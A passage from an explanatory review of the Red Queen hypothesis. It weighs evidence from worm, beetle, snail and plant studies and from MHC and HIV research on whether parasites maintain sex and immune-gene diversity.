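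Slowinski proposes instead that the parasite kills selfed offspring more often than outcrossed ones. Suppose that 80 of 100 young worms come from selfing and are all hermaphrodites, while the other 20 come from outcrossing and include 10 males, so that 10 percent of the worms are male. If the parasite kills 60 of the selfed worms and none of the others, males make up 10 of the 40 survivors, or 25 percent. The estimated outcrossing rate rises from about 20 to about 50 percent, although no worm has changed its behaviour. The remaining hermaphrodites then meet males more often, which leads to more outcrossing in the next generation.

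But if *Serratia* killed hermaphrodites more often than males, whatever their parentage, the share of males would rise even if outcrossing brought no benefit. Morran and colleagues measured deaths in whole populations, not in each sex, so their first experiment does not rule this out.

A difference in survival between the sexes is less likely to explain why selfing stayed rare in the invasion experiment. Slowinski and colleagues measured the frequency of the selfing allele itself in 12 populations at the end of the experiment, and it accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the selfing rate. The allele has no known effect on males, and it competed with an allele carried by females.

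### A bacterium that made males rarer

Morran and colleagues noted, however, that outcrossing had not increased in another experiment with *C. elegans*. Rebecca Schulte and colleagues had let the worm coevolve with *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterium that also kills worms that eat it, and published the results in 2010.

Masri, Schulte and colleagues (2013) published the counts of males from that experiment and from a second one in *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing*. In both, males were significantly *less* common in coevolving populations than in populations without the pathogen, and stayed at about 10 to 20 percent. The researchers counted offspring that had grown up without the pathogen, so the shortage was not simply due to males dying before the count.

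| | Morran and colleagues | Schulte's experiment | Second experiment in Masri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite | *Serratia marcescens* | *Bacillus thuringiensis* | *Bacillus thuringiensis* |
| Worms per population | About 750 | 120 | 500 |
| Populations per treatment | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Worm generations | 30 | 48 | 28 |
| Source of genetic variation | Mutations from a chemical | Crosses among 3 wild strains | Crosses among 16 wild strains |
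| Worms exposed to a fixed parasite | Yes | No | No |
| Outcrossing with a coevolving parasite | Higher than without it | Lower than without it | Lower than without it |

Masri and colleagues traced the shortage of males to weaknesses in the males themselves. In groups of ten exposed to the bacterium, fewer males than hermaphrodites survived for 48 hours, and the dead males contained more bacteria for their size. Males also courted and mated less when the bacterium was present, and fewer of the next generation were male. In mixed groups, nearly all the males left the patch of bacteria, so they may have met fewer hermaphrodites. The containers in the evolution experiments made escape harder, so this effect may have been smaller there.

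Surprisingly, males did not disappear despite these disadvantages. The researchers had added a few males at intervals, on average 1.25 percent of the population per generation, but earlier work suggested that this was too few to keep males above 10 percent. Masri and colleagues therefore looked for a benefit of outcrossing by comparing the grandoffspring of worms that had mated with those of worms that had selfed. In two separate tests, more of the grandoffspring of mated worms survived the pathogen, but the two groups did not differ when the pathogen was absent.

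Masri and colleagues see this benefit of outcrossing as broadly consistent with the Red Queen hypothesis, but the hypothesis may require a different one. Outcrossing raised the average resistance of the grandoffspring without making them more variable. This suggests that they benefited from carrying two different alleles of some genes, or from avoiding the effects of inbreeding. A clone could have both benefits without producing males.

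It is unclear why the two bacteria had opposite effects. Morran and colleagues suggested that their worms had more genetic variation or their parasite was more virulent. A lack of variation seems unlikely to explain the second *Bacillus* experiment, which began with worms from 16 wild strains. Masri and colleagues point out that different pathogens can affect the sexes differently, since male *C. elegans* resist one fungus better than hermaphrodites do. Because the *Bacillus* experiments had no fixed-parasite treatment, they can't show whether coevolution reduced outcrossing or any exposure to this bacterium would have.

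The bacteria may also have evolved by one strain replacing the others. These experiments began with a mixture of *Bacillus thuringiensis* strains, and in *Host–Pathogen Coevolution*, another report on coevolution between the same two species, a single highly virulent strain took over in every coevolving population. Such a takeover does not favor rare host genotypes, so there would be less reason to expect more outcrossing.

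### Recombination in flour beetles

The worm experiments concern how often animals outcross. In a species that always outcrosses, parasites might instead favour alleles that increase recombination. Biologists have looked for this effect in red flour beetles (*Tribolium castaneum*) exposed to *Nosema whitei*, a single-celled parasite that must kill its host to spread.

Kerstes and colleagues, in *Antagonistic experimental coevolution with a parasite increases host recombination frequency*, split each of eight beetle lines into two populations, one with coevolving parasites and one without. Each generation descended from 500 beetles. After 11 generations, they measured recombination in males, using genetic markers at both ends of ten stretches of chromosome. They obtained measurements for four of the coevolving lines.

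Recombination was higher in the coevolving beetles, but only in the shorter stretches. Kerstes and colleagues argue that an increase across all the chromosomes could look like this, because two markers can't recombine more than half the time. In the formula they used, the fraction of offspring with a new combination of markers is

½ tanh(2*d*),

where *d* is the distance between the markers in the units that geneticists use for recombination. If recombination doubles, *d* doubles. For a short stretch with *d* = 0.05, the fraction then rises from 5 to 10 percent. For a long one with *d* = 0.5, it rises only from 38 to 48 percent, which is harder to detect. This is a reasonable explanation, but recombination may equally have increased only in particular places. Short stretches also produce few recombinant offspring, so chance affects their estimates more.

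Other findings from the same beetles fit Red Queen dynamics. The coevolving lines kept more genetic variety than the others. A benefit of heterozygosity is an unlikely cause, because inbred beetles were not generally more susceptible. Deaths from the parasite went up and down in the early generations, but these fluctuations later faded while the beetles became more resistant and the parasites less infectious. Kerstes and colleagues suspect that the parasite, which is asexual and received no immigrants, ran out of genetic variation. If so, the advantage of extra recombination may also have been temporary.

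Unlike this experiment, an earlier one included parasites that did not evolve. According to Kerstes and colleagues, their group's first beetle study (Fischer and Schmid-Hempel, 2005) also found that recombination increased in beetles exposed to coevolving parasites. In that study, twelve generations with parasites that did not evolve made no difference, and neither did selection for insecticide resistance. A later study failed to confirm the increase with coevolving parasites. Kerstes and colleagues say those beetles probably had too little genetic variation to respond. That may be right, but they checked for it only after the result was known, so it is fair to count the beetle evidence as two positive results and one negative.

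### What selfing can show about cloning

The worm experiments compare outcrossing with selfing, whereas the original puzzle concerns clones. A selfing hermaphrodite has the same numerical advantage as a clone, because it produces almost no males. Its descendants also become nearly identical over many generations. If a worm carries two different alleles of a gene, only half its selfed offspring do, and the fraction halves again each generation. After ten generations, about one in 1,000 of the genes that began with two different alleles still has both. The extinction of selfing worms attacked by an evolving parasite is therefore relevant to what might happen to clones.

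In the early generations of selfing, recombination makes offspring differ from each other, so a new clone should be an easier target for parasites than a new selfing line.

Inbreeding has the opposite effect. Many harmful mutations do little damage as long as the other copy of the gene works. Selfing soon produces offspring with two faulty copies, which a clone avoids by keeping its mother's combination. Selfing worms might therefore fail where a clone would succeed. Inbreeding alone did not wipe out the selfing worms, which survived for 30 generations in the populations without live parasites. But inbred animals often suffer more under harsh conditions, and the coevolving *Serratia* stayed dangerous after worms had adapted to the fixed strain.

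The invading worms in the experiment by Slowinski and colleagues also differed from a clone in that they could still mate with males. Their descendants could therefore pick up new resistance alleles, and the selfing allele could move into other genetic backgrounds. A clone, however, produces only daughters. With a full twofold advantage, a clone that started at 5 percent of the population would reach 98 percent in ten generations, leaving the parasite less time to adapt.

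These experiments show that coevolving parasites can make outcrossing worthwhile despite the cost of males. They cannot show whether true clones would do as badly as self-fertilizing hosts. Koskella and Lively's snail experiment used true clones but included no sexual snails to compete with them.

Males may also speed up adaptation for a reason unrelated to varied offspring. *Reproductive system, temperature, and genetic background effects in experimentally evolving populations* (2024), which reports an evolution experiment with *C. elegans* at different temperatures, describes how competition for mates could have this effect if the best-adapted males father the most offspring. Selfing lines and clones lack this competition. If it matters in the *Serratia* experiments, part of the benefit of outcrossing comes from selection among males, and that part would be smaller in species where males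 compete less.

### Induced mutations and small populations

The *Serratia* experiments depended on genetic variation. In *The Integral Role of Genetic Variation in the Evolution of Outcrossing*, Parrish, Penley and Morran (2016) found that exposure to the parasite increased outcrossing in genetically variable populations of *C. elegans* but not in inbred ones. In most of these experiments, the variation came from a chemical that caused about 1,000 mutations in each lineage. Selection had not had time to remove the harmful ones, as it would have in a wild population. Outcrossing can separate useful mutations from harmful ones, as sex did in the yeast experiments, so a large supply of new mutations may make outcrossing look more useful than it usually is.

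In the invasion experiment, four of the 12 starting populations came directly from worms that had recently received the mutations. The other eight had since gone through 30 generations of selection, which should have removed many of the worst mutations. Selfing evolved in much the same way in both groups, which is some evidence that the worst mutations had little effect on the result.

Small populations are a more general problem. In a population of a few hundred, chance can give sex an advantage even without parasites, and can also hide their effect. Papkou, Schalkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution*, report that in small beetle populations, chance had affected recombination more than the parasite had.

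Papkou and colleagues tested the effect of population size by letting *C. elegans* and *Bacillus thuringiensis* coevolve for 23 generations in 16 populations, each with either 100 or 3,000 worms. They kept worm density the same so that the bacterium could spread equally well at both sizes. In the large populations, evolution raised the number of eggs the worms carried when exposed to bacteria from the first generation, but lowered it when they were exposed to bacteria from the tenth. Fluctuating selection can produce such a reversal, but an arms race would not. The small populations showed no clear reversal. Schulte's populations, with 120 worms, were close to the smaller size, so they may have been too small for Red Queen dynamics.

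The traits that evolve also depend on which animals the researchers keep. Papkou and colleagues collected eggs from dead worms as well as living ones, because the eggs can survive their mother's death. Their worms evolved to produce more eggs and became less resistant to the original bacterium. In the *Serratia* experiments, only worms that reached the food could found the next generation. Penley, Ha and Morran (2017) found in *Evolution of Caenorhabditis elegans host defense under selection by the bacterial parasite* that worms selected this way evolved better defences.

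### Whether being rare was an advantage

The *Serratia* experiments did not test whether outcrossed offspring do better because their genotypes are rare. Outcrossing could instead have helped the worms steadily improve their defences against increasingly infectious bacteria, in an arms race that gave rare genotypes no advantage. The method may have encouraged an arms race, because in every generation the researchers kept only bacteria that had killed worms.

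Exposing hosts to new parasites that don't coevolve with them is not enough to keep outcrossing high. *Turnover in local parasite populations temporarily favors host outcrossing over self‐fertilization* reports that when worms already adapted to one *Serratia* strain were exposed to new strains derived from it, outcrossing gained only a temporary advantage. This supports the view that the parasite must keep changing, but it would have to do so whether coevolution was an arms race or a cycle.

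Rarity may have mattered less in the invasion experiment than the hypothesis suggests. The selfing worms started at about 5 percent of the population. If their genotype was rare, they should have escaped infection at first and spread until the parasites adapted to them. Yet with the coevolving parasite, selfing was rare at all four counts, in generations 10, 15, 21 and 33. A brief rise and fall before generation 10 could have gone unnoticed. The invaders may also have had the same resistance alleles as many of the outcrossing worms, since the researchers had given both the same genetic background. In that case, the invaders' resistance alleles would never have been rare.

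Slowinski and colleagues acknowledge that the kind of selection in their experiments is still unclear, and they do not consider their results a comprehensive test of the hypothesis. Researchers could investigate this by starting the same selfing line at several frequencies. If rarity protects the line, it should do better against coevolving bacteria when it starts at 5 percent than at 50 percent. If selfing worms instead adapt too slowly, the starting frequency should make little difference.

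The best current evidence for fluctuating selection in *C. elegans* comes from its coevolution with *Bacillus thuringiensis*, but that coevolution reduced outcrossing in the experiments that measured it. Experiments with *Serratia* provide the best evidence that parasites can maintain outcrossing, although nobody has yet shown that rare genotypes have an advantage in that system.

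## Asexual forms at the edges of a species' range

The places where sexual and asexual relatives live today may reflect thousands of years of competition, whereas laboratory experiments last for dozens of generations. Asexual forms are often more common than their sexual relatives at high latitudes and altitudes, on islands, in deserts and in disturbed habitats, as Haag and Ebert describe in *A new hypothesis to explain geographic parthenogenesis* (2004). Albert Vandel named this pattern geographic parthenogenesis in 1928, and later biologists extended it to land that glaciers had recently uncovered.

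In the common dandelion, for example, plants with two sets of chromosomes reproduce sexually, while those with three make seeds without fertilization. Both kinds grow in central Europe, but only the asexual kind extends into Scandinavia. In the alpine hawkweed, a relative of the dandelion, the two kinds do not overlap. *Geographical parthenogenesis, genome size variation and pollen production* (Mráz, Chrtek and Šingliarová, 2009) examined 23 populations across Europe and found sexual plants only in the Eastern and Southern Carpathians. The pattern also occurs in desert geckos of the *Heteronotia binoei* group, which *Geographic parthenogenesis in the Australian arid zone* (Kearney, Moussalli and colleagues, 2003) analysed in terms of climate.

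The pattern has many exceptions. *Explaining the geographic distributions of sexual and asexual populations* (1998) cites a survey by Bierzychudek that compared the ranges of sexual plants and their close asexual relatives in 43 cases. The asexual plant lived further north in 76 percent of them. But the cases came from only ten genera, and related plants may show the pattern for the same reason. *Extremely Widespread Parthenogenesis and a Trade-Off Between Alternative Forms of Reproduction* reports that at least 18 mayfly species have both sexual and asexual populations, and that only two of them show the pattern. Even in plants, altitude is a poor predictor of where asexual forms grow. In Switzerland, sexual dandelions grow higher up than asexual ones, according to Hörandl's *Geographical Parthenogenesis in Alpine and Arctic Plants* (2023).

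### Whether the margins have fewer parasites

In 1978 Glesener and Tilman explained the pattern by the number of other species an organism has to deal with. They proposed that parasites, predators and competitors make sex worthwhile in well-populated habitats, while asexual forms succeed in sparsely inhabited ones, where the physical environment matters more. Bell's 1982 book also treated the places where asexual forms live as a clue to the benefits of sex.

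The parasite version of this argument assumes that hosts at the margins meet fewer parasites, or parasites that are less well adapted to them, and that parasites hold clones back elsewhere. If both are true, clones should keep their numerical advantage at the margins and take over there. The lottery model fits the pattern badly because it predicts the most sex in harsh, unpredictable places. The tangled bank model fits as well as the parasite explanation does, since competition for food should also be weaker where few organisms live.

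*Geographic parthenogenesis and plant-enemy interactions in the common dandelion* (Verhoeven and Biere, 2013) mentions two large studies that found no decrease in herbivore damage toward high latitudes, although biologists had long accepted that plants have fewer enemies there. Those studies compared many species, whereas Verhoeven and Biere looked for a trend within one, in 18 dandelion populations between eastern France and southern Sweden. The eight northern populations were entirely asexual, and most of the ten southern ones were mainly sexual.

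A weevil that eats dandelion seeds infested an average of 37 percent of seed heads in the south and 13 percent in the north. A rust fungus infected 26 percent of southern plants and 7 percent of northern ones, but populations varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. Verhoeven and Biere also grew plants from eight of the populations in soil containing microbes from each of the eight sites. Microbes from the southern sites reduced growth more, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

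Hörandl concludes that studies of plants do not support the Red Queen explanation and treats the rust and soil results as showing no difference. This reads too much into them, because with so few populations a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance. All three enemies were more common or more harmful in the south. The dandelion results modestly support the first premise.

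The dandelion evidence gives very little support to the second premise. The weevil eats up to 30 percent of the seeds in an infested head, so even in the south it destroys at most about 11 percent of all seeds. If it attacked only asexual plants, that loss would cancel an asexual advantage of only about 1.12-fold. The rust is a better candidate for offsetting the asexual advantage, since it infected 81 percent of plants in one sexual population, but nobody has measured how much it harms dandelions. Three of the seven mainly sexual populations had no visible rust, while a fully asexual Dutch population had it on 49 percent of its plants. The soil microbes were no more harmful to plants from their own site than to plants from elsewhere, so they showed no sign of adaptation to the local dandelions.

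Because every northern population was asexual, anything else that varies between France and Sweden could also explain where sex occurs. Verhoeven and Biere say that a better test would compare randomly chosen populations. Within the south, populations with more asexual plants tended to have less rust and fewer weevils, but neither trend was significant.

In the alpine hawkweed, even the first premise fails for the enemies studied so far. *The Red Queen hypothesis and geographical parthenogenesis in the alpine hawkweed* (2017) reports that specialist seed-eaters attacked sexual and asexual populations about equally often and severely, with no consistent trend by latitude or altitude. Genetically varied populations suffered as much seed predation as uniform ones or more, although the researchers had expected less. This is weaker evidence against the parasite explanation than it seems, because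 varied populations may persist where attacks are common, as sexual snails seem to in heavily infected lakes. The study did not cover diseases, which could still differ between the Carpathians and the rest of the range.

### Whether clones suffer more where parasites are common

Bagworm moths in Finland seemed at first to fit the parasite account well. Their main enemies are parasitoids, insects whose larvae feed on a host and kill it. Kumpulainen, Grapputo and Mappes (2004) sampled 38 sites for *Parasites and Sexual Reproduction in Psychid Moths* and found that sexual moths dominated where parasitoids were common, while asexual moths were abundant where parasitoids were rare.

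Some sites have both sexual and asexual moths, which allows a more direct test. If parasitoids hold the asexual moths back, they should attack them more often than the sexual moths living beside them. *Low parasitism rates in parthenogenetic bagworm moths* (2012) describes a study that used DNA to identify whether parasitized hosts were sexual or asexual. The asexual moths were less parasitized. The researchers attributed this to timing, because the two kinds develop on different schedules and parasitoids are active at particular times.

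Timing could also explain the original correlation. Suppose that parasitoids attack 40 percent of sexual moths and 10 percent of asexual moths at every site. The parasitism rate will be 37 percent at a site where 90 percent of the moths are sexual, and 13 percent at a site where 10 percent are sexual. Parasitism will then be more common where sex is more common, although parasitoids do nothing to favour sex.

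The asexual moth may also not be a uniform clone. Chevasco (2012), in *Evolution and Ecological Aspects of Parthenogenetic and Sexual Bagworm Moths*, reports unexpected genetic diversity in it and suggests that this might help protect it from parasitoids.

Treating all asexual animals in a species as one group can hide differences in parasitism, as it does in gibel carp. These fish include both sexual individuals and females that produce clonal offspring. *MHC genes and parasitism in Carassius gibelio* found no significant overall difference in parasites between the two. But clonal fish with the most common immune genotype carried more parasite species than sexual fish did, though the number of individual parasites did not differ.

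In one Finnish rock pool, parasites helped an asexual form take over. Lohr and Haag (2020), in *Parasite-driven replacement of a sexual by a closely related asexual taxon*, followed the water flea *Daphnia pulex* in a 1.6-square-metre pool. *Daphnia* that reproduce sexually about once a year had dominated the pool. In 2006 an epidemic of a single-celled parasite broke out, and asexual *Daphnia*, previously rare, replaced them completely. In experiments with animals from other pools in the area, the asexuals were harder to infect and suffered less once infected.

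This is the opposite of what the parasite account of geography predicts, but it may still fit the Red Queen hypothesis. The asexual lineages probably arrived from North America in ships' ballast water about a century earlier, whereas the parasite is native to Europe. Lohr and Haag suggest that the parasite had adapted to the common sexual *Daphnia* and that the newcomers benefited from being rare. If so, the parasite should become better at infecting the asexuals as they spread. If the asexuals are simply more resistant, their advantage should last. Either way, an invading clone may do well where parasites are common.

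### Other advantages at the margins

An asexual form might reach the margins first because one female, or even one egg, can found a population. If the ability to reproduce alone matters, asexual plants that need no pollen should spread further than those that still need it to make the tissue that feeds the seed. Hörandl found that the plants that need no pollen do have larger ranges, which extend closer to the poles. Many sexual species in the North American genus *Boechera* can also reproduce alone, by fertilizing themselves, and the genus shows hardly any geographic parthenogenesis.

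The distribution of another North American plant, *Townsendia hookeri*, is hard to explain by latitude alone. Only asexual plants live in the area that glaciers once covered, but sexual plants live both south and north of it, in refuges that stayed free of ice. If parasites became steadily scarcer towards the north, asexual plants should have taken over the northern refuge too. Rapid colonization by single plants explains the pattern better, unless the newly exposed land also had fewer parasites than the refuges.

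Clones at the margins may also tolerate a wider range of conditions. New clones arise repeatedly from sexual ancestors, and only the most broadly tolerant might survive in harsh or variable places. North American hawthorns include widespread clones of this sort. Many other asexual plants occasionally reproduce sexually and include numerous genotypes, so a single hardy clone cannot explain their success.

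Many asexual forms differ from their sexual relatives in more than reproduction, which complicates comparisons between them. The all-female whiptail lizards of North America, for example, arose from crosses between species. According to *Speciation by hybridization* (2025), they often predominate in disturbed places or where two habitats meet, which may suit animals intermediate between their parent species. Asexual plants and insects often have extra sets of chromosomes. Plants with extra sets are more common in cold climates even when they reproduce sexually, so the extra chromosomes could explain part of the pattern. Lundmark and Saura (2006) make a similar point about insects in *Asexuality alone does not explain the success of clonal forms in insects*. But extra chromosomes cannot be the whole explanation. *Difference in reproductive mode rather than ploidy explains niche differentiation*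 reports that in an alpine cinquefoil, the way the plants reproduced explained differences in habitat better than the number of chromosome sets did.

Another possible explanation is that sexual plants or animals at the edge of the range keep mating with immigrants from the centre, whose genes suit different conditions. A clone avoids this because it does not mix its genes with the immigrants' genes.

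Haag and Ebert proposed that the sexuals suffer from inbreeding. Marginal populations are often small, die out frequently and start again from a few founders. Each time two unrelated individuals found a sexual population, their descendants lose on average a quarter of the heterozygosity, the share of genes with two different alleles. After three such foundings, only about 42 percent is left. A clone avoids this loss, even if a single female founds the population. Immigrants that mate with inbred sexuals can restore the population's health for a while. A clone that arises from such a cross keeps the benefit, but the sexuals lose it again at the next founding.

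*Daphnia pulex* fits this explanation. It is mostly sexual in the stable ponds of central Europe and mostly asexual in northern Scandinavia, where populations often live in small rock pools, die out and start again. Asexual animals and plants are also often more heterozygous than their sexual relatives, as Haag and Ebert predict, although a hybrid origin would have the same effect. Their explanation gives sex an additional disadvantage at the margins, but leaves open what offsets its usual disadvantage elsewhere, which could still be parasites.

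The distribution of sexual and asexual populations can help to separate some of these explanations. *Does ecology shape geographical parthenogenesis?* (2024) cites a 2016 review by Tilquin and Kokko for cases in which the two form a patchwork with no clear environmental gradient. Chance colonization by single females could easily produce such a patchwork. Parasites could also produce one if their own distribution is patchy, but not if they decline gradually.

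### The mud snail abroad

The New Zealand snail *Potamopyrgus antipodarum* has spread to 39 countries, where its populations are entirely asexual. Najev and Neiman (2024), in *Invasive freshwater snails are less sensitive to population density than native conspecifics*, note that only a handful of lineages account for this spread and that most of them came from the North Island. Some populations have reached 500,000 snails per square metre. In New Zealand, sterilizing worms adapt to common clones, so the clones may flourish abroad because they left the worms behind.

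The clones' spread does not show this, because they had other advantages. A single asexual female can start a population, and the successful lineages tolerate a wide range of conditions. Najev and Neiman raised snails at three densities for up to 11 months. Native lineages grew less than half as fast when crowded as when nearly alone, but crowding did not significantly affect the growth of invasive ones. Such tolerance of crowding might help clones keep growing in dense populations. However, the growth comparison covered only three native and two invasive lineages, and even when crowded, the invasive snails did not grow faster than the native ones.

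Every population abroad is asexual, so none of them can show whether clones would replace sexual snails where the worms are absent. Lake Alexandrina is more informative. Its snails are mostly sexual in the shallows and mostly clonal in deeper water, and a single female's ability to found a population cannot explain that difference.

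## Parasites and the diversity of immune genes

Biologists can sequence some of the resistance genes in vertebrates, whereas in snails or dandelions they usually have to infer them from patterns of infection. The best known of the vertebrate genes belong to the major histocompatibility complex (MHC), a cluster that includes the most variable genes in the vertebrate genome. In humans these genes are called HLA, for human leukocyte antigen. If parasites adapt to common host genotypes, the effect should be visible in the MHC.

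### What MHC molecules do

Cells continually cut up some of the proteins inside them. An MHC molecule holds a fragment in a groove and displays it on the cell's surface, where immune cells called T cells can check it. T cells normally ignore fragments of the body's own proteins, but if a fragment comes from a virus, a killer T cell destroys the infected cell. The MHC molecules that display these fragments are called class I, and according to *Beyond histocompatibility*, a 2026 review, nearly all cells with a nucleus carry them. Class II molecules occur mainly on specialized immune cells and display fragments of material from outside the cell to helper T cells, which coordinate the immune response.

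Each allele's protein has a groove of a slightly different shape, so it holds a different set of fragments. A virus can therefore escape one allele by changing a single fragment, but T cells can still detect it in a person with other alleles.

The IPD-IMGT/HLA Database's *Statistics* page listed 43,758 HLA alleles in early 2026. The gene HLA-B alone had 10,876, which code for 6,451 different proteins. These totals rise as laboratories sequence more people, and the database held only 964 alleles when it opened in 1998. Many alleles also have nearly the same function, and immunologists sort most HLA-A and HLA-B alleles into just nine "supertypes" according to the fragments their proteins hold. Even so, a single population can have more than 100 alleles of one MHC gene.

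### Three ways parasites could preserve the alleles

Under heterozygote advantage, an individual with two different alleles resists more parasites because it can display more fragments. Under rare-allele advantage, parasites evolve to escape the common alleles, so rare ones protect better, just as rare clones do. Under fluctuating selection, the parasites present vary by place or year, and each favours different alleles, however common those alleles are. *MHC Diversity Across Time and Space* (2025) points out that all three can operate together. Of the three, the Red Queen hypothesis relies only on rare-allele advantage.

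Heterozygote advantage and rare-allele advantage are hard to separate because rare alleles occur mostly in heterozygotes, as explained in *Only rare classical MHC-I alleles are highly expressed*, a 2024 paper on house sparrows. If allele *A* makes up 90 percent of the copies of a gene and allele *a* the other 10 percent, and animals mate at random, about 95 percent of the animals that carry *a* are heterozygotes.

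| Genotype | Share of animals | Infected, if heterozygotes are protected | Infected, if the rare allele protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AA* | 81% | 40% | 40% |
| *Aa* | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| *aa* | 1% | 40% | 20% |

The two explanations make different predictions only for *aa* animals. A survey of 500 animals would include about five of these. One explanation predicts that two of the five will be infected and the other predicts one, a difference too small for any field study to detect. If only rare alleles are highly expressed, as the sparrow paper's title indicates, carriers might resist disease because they make more of the molecule, rather than because parasites have not yet adapted to it.

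Theorists also disagree about whether heterozygote advantage could preserve so many alleles. Suppose that *n* alleles are equally common and that homozygotes, which have two copies of the same allele, lose a fraction *s* of their fitness. One individual in *n* is homozygous, so average fitness is 1 − *s*/*n*. A new allele occurs at first only in heterozygotes, which gives it an advantage of about *s*/*n*. If *s* is 0.2, the advantage is 2 percent with ten alleles but only 0.2 percent with 100. With 100 alleles, one that is even slightly worse than the others in some other way will disappear.

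Siljestam and Rueffler (2024), in *Heterozygote advantage can explain the extraordinary diversity of immune genes*, acknowledged that earlier models could not reliably preserve many more than ten alleles, and built one in which heterozygote advantage alone produced realistic diversity. Cherry (2026), in *Heterozygote advantage cannot explain MHC diversity*, replied that this result is too sensitive to the model's parameter values to account for diversity in so many species. Cherry also argued that selection for heterozygotes would favour versions of the MHC that work well even in homozygotes, which would remove most of the advantage of being heterozygous. For example, a chromosome might carry two different MHC genes side by side, so that even a homozygote would display both sets of fragments.

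Cherry's first objection seems strong, because MHC genes are highly variable in animals as different as fish and people. But rare-allele advantage should also weaken as alleles accumulate. If 100 alleles are equally common, a parasite gains little by escaping any one of them.

### HIV and common HLA types

HIV evolves fast enough for researchers to watch it adapt to human immune genes. The molecule encoded by the allele HLA-B\*51 displays an eight-amino-acid fragment of one of the virus's enzymes. A mutation that changes the fragment's last amino acid usually weakens the molecule's hold on it (EvMed Review, 2009), and killer T cells then respond less effectively.

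In *Adaptation of HIV-1 to human leukocyte antigen class I* (2009), Yuka Kawashima and colleagues compared viral sequences and HLA alleles from more than 2,800 people in nine groups on five continents. The escape mutation was more common in groups where HLA-B\*51 was more common. The same pattern held across 14 mutations that affect viral fragments displayed by this and other HLA alleles.

In Japan, where HLA-B\*51 is relatively common, 66 percent of infected people without the allele had the mutated virus, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le VIH s'adapte au système immunitaire*. In Britain and Africa, where the allele is much rarer, only 15 to 20 percent of people had that virus. The mutation does not help the virus evade HLA-B\*51 in someone who lacks the allele, so many of these Japanese patients had probably caught a virus that had adapted to other people.

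If HIV adapts to common HLA types, people with those types should have more virus in their blood. This pattern appeared in a study of 481 infected men in Chicago, published in 2003. Men with the most common HLA-B supertype averaged about 17,200 copies of the virus per millilitre, against 10,300 for men without it. Men with the rarest averaged 4,600, against 15,400 for men without it. However, the rarest supertype includes HLA-B\*57, an allele known to control HIV well. With carriers of that allele excluded, the difference for the rarest supertype was no longer statistically significant, although only 20 men with the supertype remained.

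The researchers then looked at 220 men whose two copies of a gene belonged to the same supertype, which largely removes heterozygote advantage from the comparison. Men with more common supertypes tended to have more virus, but the correlation was weak, at 0.11. The comparison also covers only nine supertypes, so one or two that happen to work well against HIV could have a large influence. aidsmap reports a related finding from Switzerland, where rare HLA types were more likely than common ones to produce a killer T-cell response to the virus.

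Heterozygote advantage also applies to HIV. In the Chicago group, men homozygous for two class I genes developed AIDS after an average of 5.8 years, compared with 8.3 years for men heterozygous for all three. Carrington, Nelson and colleagues had also found in *HLA and HIV-1* (1999) that AIDS began later in patients with the greatest variety of class I alleles.

All this evidence concerns how the virus changes, which is only half of the cycle. Nobody has shown that HLA-B\*51 is becoming rarer because HIV has adapted to it, and the epidemic has lasted only a few human generations. The allele also might not regain its value if it did become rare. *T-cell responses to sequentially emerging viral escape mutants* (2020) reports that many escape mutations do not weaken the virus, so they can persist and accumulate. In North America, mutations associated with HLA types have become about twice as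 common since the 1980s. This accumulation resembles gene-for-gene infection in which evading resistance does not weaken the parasite, so the parasite that evades it takes over and the cycles stop. Other escape mutations weaken the virus and tend to disappear in people without the relevant allele, so they could be part of a cycle.

The damage to human resistance so far may be small. *Genotypic and Functional Impact of HIV-1 Adaptation to Its Host Population* (2014) concludes that escape mutations have spread gradually in North America, but not far enough to have major immediate effects on immunity. But where HIV is more common, observations reviewed in *Rapid HIV-1 Disease Progression* (2016) suggest that viral adaptation has already made some protective HLA alleles less effective.

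### Experiments with mice and guppies

Laboratory animals avoid most of the problems of comparing human populations. In 2012 Jason Kubinak and colleagues published an experiment with three strains of mice that had different MHC alleles but were otherwise almost identical. *Deep Sequencing of MHC-Adapted Viral Lines Reveals Complex Recombinational Exchanges* (Middlebrook, Stark and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Kubinak's team passed a leukemia virus through ten mice or groups of mice of the same strain in succession, leaving it in each for 12 days. They then infected all three strains with each adapted virus.

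In 17 of 18 comparisons, the virus multiplied better or caused more severe disease in the mouse strain it had previously infected than in a new one. All the mice were homozygous, so heterozygote advantage could not explain this. The viruses had adapted to particular MHC types and become less suited to others, as rare-allele advantage requires.

How the viruses adapted is unclear. Middlebrook and colleagues sequenced them, expecting each MHC type to have favoured its own set of common mutations, especially in the fragments that T cells recognize, but found neither pattern. Viruses from the same strain of mice resembled each other more than viruses from different strains, but only for two of the three MHC types. The infection results are still good evidence of adaptation, since they do not depend on knowing the mutations.

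Phillips, Cable and colleagues (2018), in *Immunogenetic novelty confers a selective advantage in host-pathogen coevolution*, tested wild MHC alleles in guppies, which are small tropical fish. They crossed fish from two streams that shared no MHC alleles, then let the offspring mate at random. In the next generation, some fish had MHC alleles only from the first stream, some only from the second, and some from both. Their other genes were a mixture from the two streams, so differences in infection between these groups were unlikely to come from genes elsewhere in the genome.

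The researchers put two parasitic worms from one of the original streams on each fish's tail fin and counted the worms every other day for 17 days. Among the 209 survivors, fish with only novel alleles (those absent from the worms' home stream) had 35 percent fewer worms over the course of the infection than fish with only local alleles. The number of different alleles a fish carried did not significantly affect its number of worms, which is evidence against heterozygote advantage for this parasite.

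However, a new allele must spread from a low frequency, when nearly every copy is in a heterozygote. Guppies with one novel and one local allele had about as many worms as guppies with only local ones. The molecules of a novel supertype hold different kinds of fragments, and fish with at least one such supertype had 27 percent fewer worms than fish whose novel alleles all belonged to familiar supertypes. In simulations based partly on these data, at least 11 percent of new alleles became established in a population, as did at least 54 percent of those that were also new supertypes. Without selection, fewer than 0.1 percent of new alleles became established.

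The guppy and mouse experiments show that parasites adapted to familiar MHC types do worse against unfamiliar ones. Neither experiment followed an allele through the full cycle of becoming common, losing its advantage, becoming rare and recovering. *Twenty years of tuberculosis-driven selection*, a 2025 study of wild meerkats, states that robust evidence of this full cycle was still missing from natural populations. The study attributes changes in the meerkats' MHC to tuberculosis, but selection by one disease can change allele frequencies without favouring rare alleles.

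### Alleles older than the species that carry them

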